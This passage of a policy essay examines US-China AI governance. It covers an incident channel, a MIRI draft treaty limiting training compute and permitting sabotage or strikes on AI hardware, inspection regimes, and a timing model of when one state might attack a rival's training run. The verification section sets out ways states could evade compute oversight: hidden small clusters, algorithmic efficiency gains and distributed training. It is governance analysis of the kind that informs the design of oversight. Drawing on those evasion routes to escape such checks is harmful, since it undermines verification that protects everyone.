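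The incident channel is a managerial tool in its early stages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. In mid-November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments also had no existing definition of a serious incident to borrow. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when one country should raise an AI incident with others.

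Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each government has agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds. The choice of officials matters too. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch at an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, by contrast, naval officers on both sides had shared rules to discuss.

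Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but does not list any. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment concerns who may launch an attack and does not limit which systems either country may train. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

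International bodies with wider membership have not filled the gap. All 193 UN members were invited to the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, 2026). The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not require governments to apply it to their national security work.

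As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, so the builder has no treaty obligation to which the managerial model could apply. A worried government can still ask questions, but "we are allowed to do this" is a complete answer. Iraq and Iran, by contrast, had promised not to build nuclear weapons, so inspectors could check whether they were keeping that promise.

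The attacker, however, is bound by the UN Charter. Bombing a data centre would be a use of force under Article 2(4), and a rival's unfinished AI system is not an armed attack that would justify self-defence under Article 51. Spying is not a use of force. The law is less clear on cyberattacks, and a government could exploit that uncertainty. Many international lawyers judge a cyberattack by its effects, so one that wrecked a power plant would probably count as force, while one that spoiled a training run might not.

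### A draft treaty

The model could apply if a treaty set limits that governments accepted in advance. The most detailed draft of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that believes superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

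The draft limits training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It bans runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded by 2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴. Before a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations starts, a government must report the run's code, data and expected size, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. Smaller runs need no approval.

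Governments would also have to move almost all their AI chips into declared facilities. The draft exempts only clusters with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find and register its larger clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

If one government suspects another, it can ask for an explanation. The other must acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the matter goes to an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China. The council can send inspectors to a suspected site, and the host must admit them within 24 hours.

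Article XII of the draft also permits force. A government may take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that another country, member or not, is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits or is about to. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. Except in an emergency, the government should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. Other members agree not to retaliate.

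The draft combines the two models of compliance, as this table shows.

| Provision | Model it follows |
|---|---|
| Advance reports on training runs and a register of chips | Managerial (transparency) |
| A technical body that answers questions about which research is restricted | Managerial (unclear terms) |
| 120 days to locate and register chips | Managerial (time lag) |
| Questions, answers and closed technical meetings | Managerial (jawboning) |
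| Inspectors' approval before a run can start | Both, because inspectors can refuse |
| Large AI facilities reserved for members | Enforcement (exclusion) |
| Surrender of hardware, or sanctions, after a violation | Enforcement |
| Sabotage or military attack | Enforcement by force |

Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before they attack. This is a sensible use of managerial procedure, but two other features of the draft work against it. The first is that the draft assumes any training run that breaks the limits without authorisation is meant to create superintelligence. Chayes and Chayes would begin by asking whether the builder had misunderstood the rule or lost control of a private company. Under the draft, either failure could help justify an attack.

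The other difficulty is that the Executive Council can order an inspection only if all its members agree, so China could block one in China and the United States could block one in America. Either could still act alone under Article XII. In a dispute between these two most important members, the accused country could therefore stop the managerial procedure but not prevent an attack. The draft reduces this problem by letting each country run its own verification effort and giving both all the technical body's information.

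Nobody manages the attacker's compliance in the nuclear system. The draft improves on this by letting a government complain that another has misused Protective Actions and by requiring the council to review each one. Other countries would also learn more from the required statement than they do from most Article 51 reports. But the review comes after the attack, and the attacker may have a veto on the council.

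The legal basis for these attacks is doubtful. Scher and colleagues cite Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But a country could be months or years from building a dangerous system, and even then might not intend to use it against anyone. Governments can agree to tolerate attacks that the Charter would otherwise prohibit, but under Article 103 their obligations under the Charter prevail over any conflicting treaty. A country that never joined the treaty has not agreed to tolerate attacks, yet the draft applies Article XII to such countries, as well as to members that have withdrawn.

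Scher and colleagues list the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 as precedents. They add that a precedent shows a measure is possible, not that it will work. After the attacks of 1998 and 2025, inspectors lost access to much of what they had been monitoring.

They argue that the threat should be explicit because deterrence is essential to the agreement and spelling out the conditions may discourage abuse. An advocate of enforcement would agree, since the gain from secretly building superintelligence could be far larger than any ordinary penalty. A defender of the managerial model could answer that governments will disclose less if their disclosures might be used to choose targets. Both effects are plausible, and no existing AI treaty provides evidence of which would be stronger.

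### Can inspectors verify limits on AI?

The first argument for verification is that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At that speed they would need about 100 weeks to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. A large cluster needs a lot of electricity and is hard to hide from satellites. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing researchers and offering asylum to whistleblowers. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

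Inspectors have to check whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks both. Proving that there is no undeclared building is much harder than counting the chips in a declared one, and nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in Iraq.

Even at a declared site, inspectors cannot tell what the chips are computing by counting them. They could find out by examining the code, but might also learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a facility and report only whether it complied, an idea they call speculative. Cryptography could also let an owner prove a fact about a computation without revealing the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that earlier versions of this approach failed to hide the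 AI model's design, which companies often keep secret. Scher and colleagues think current systems for remote monitoring probably have security flaws, so they would station inspectors at the sites or keep the chips switched off until the technology improved.

Better algorithms create a more basic problem, because they let a country achieve the same result with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After *t* years, a system that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

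10²⁴ / 3^*t*

At that rate it would take about 10²² after a little over four years. A country could then build it without crossing the draft's threshold for monitoring. This is why the draft also restricts research on algorithms, even though a few researchers with ordinary computers are much harder to monitor than a data centre.

Progress in distributed training, which spreads one run over many sites, would also weaken the limits on chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that clusters too small to matter alone might be combined for a large run. Scher and colleagues also think it is much easier to check whether somebody is training a new system than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research on its successor. In August 2025, it was not obvious to them that existing systems could speed up the creation of superintelligence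 by doing such research. A treaty that relies on that judgement becomes less secure as AI takes over more of the research.

More recent work does not settle the dispute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies ways to track chips, inspect sites and enforce limits. It assesses only whether these methods are technically feasible, leaving aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and it does not cover consumer graphics chips. A method could therefore be judged feasible even if no government would allow it inside its military data centres.

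The optimists have the better case on large training runs at known sites, and the sceptics on secret projects and improvements in algorithms. A government could therefore receive accurate reports about a rival's known training runs and still fear its secret projects or better algorithms.

### A training run that finishes first

An invented example shows how much depends on timing. Countries A and B agree to limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. When one questions the other, explanation and inspection take 60 days in total. B starts a 45-day run close to the limit. A notices it on the first day and asks about it at once, but the run will end 15 days before the inspection process does.

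B will finish 15 days before A gets its answer. By then B can copy the model elsewhere, so destroying the data centre would achieve little. A must decide by day 45 whether to attack, when it knows hardly more than it did at the start.

Suppose A believes there is a probability *p* that the run will give B a decisive lead. Let *L* be the harm that this would do to A, and *S* the cost of attacking, including retaliation and condemnation. If an attack would certainly stop the run, and A cares only about these costs, it attacks when

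*p* × *L* > *S*

Let *L* be 1,000 and *S* be 200, so that A attacks if *p* is above 20 per cent. A's initial estimate is 30 per cent, so it would attack. Suppose that an inspection could finish in time. A reassuring result would lower the estimate to 5 per cent, and A would hold back. An alarming one would raise it to 90 per cent, and A would attack with more confidence. To be consistent with its initial estimate, A must expect a reassuring result about 71 per cent of the time. A timely inspection would therefore prevent an attack in about seven cases out of ten, while one that ended on day 60 would come too late to prevent any.

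The two countries could shorten the procedure, as the MIRI draft does with its five-day deadline. They could also require B to pause the run while A's question is open, so that the delay falls on B. A might then question every run to slow B down, so the treaty would need to limit such requests. The MIRI draft avoids part of this problem by requiring approval before a run starts, though inspectors could abuse their power to refuse.

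With enough time, consultation could remove some of A's fears. For example, the two countries might be counting operations differently. Suppose B's chips use a fast, less precise kind of arithmetic, and B counts two of these operations as one standard operation. B's total is 0.9 × 10²⁴, within the limit, while A counts every operation and gets 1.8 × 10²⁴. The MIRI draft uses the higher count, so B would have to shorten the run, but A would learn that B had misread a definition and was not trying to escape the treaty.

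A might also have mistaken a civilian project for a military one. If B is training a model to forecast the weather, inspectors could confirm this for A by examining the data and code. They could also find that a private company had started the training run without B's permission. B would then need to control the company, and A could offer technical help, which is the managerial remedy for weak capacity.

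But A may be right. B may have found a better algorithm that will give it a decisive lead from a run of 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations. B would then have kept its promise, and its honest answers would confirm that A is about to fall behind. If the run is instead over the limit and B knows it, questioning may expose the breach, but B has little reason to stop when it expects to finish before anyone can respond. Inspectors can correct either country's mistaken fears, but in both these cases the shift in power is real and would still be dangerous after an inspection.

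The governments might still avoid an attack by negotiating. B could share the system's benefits, accept joint control of it or agree to a lower limit for both governments. These would be new concessions, and B would have to decide that making them was worth more than the lead it was about to gain.
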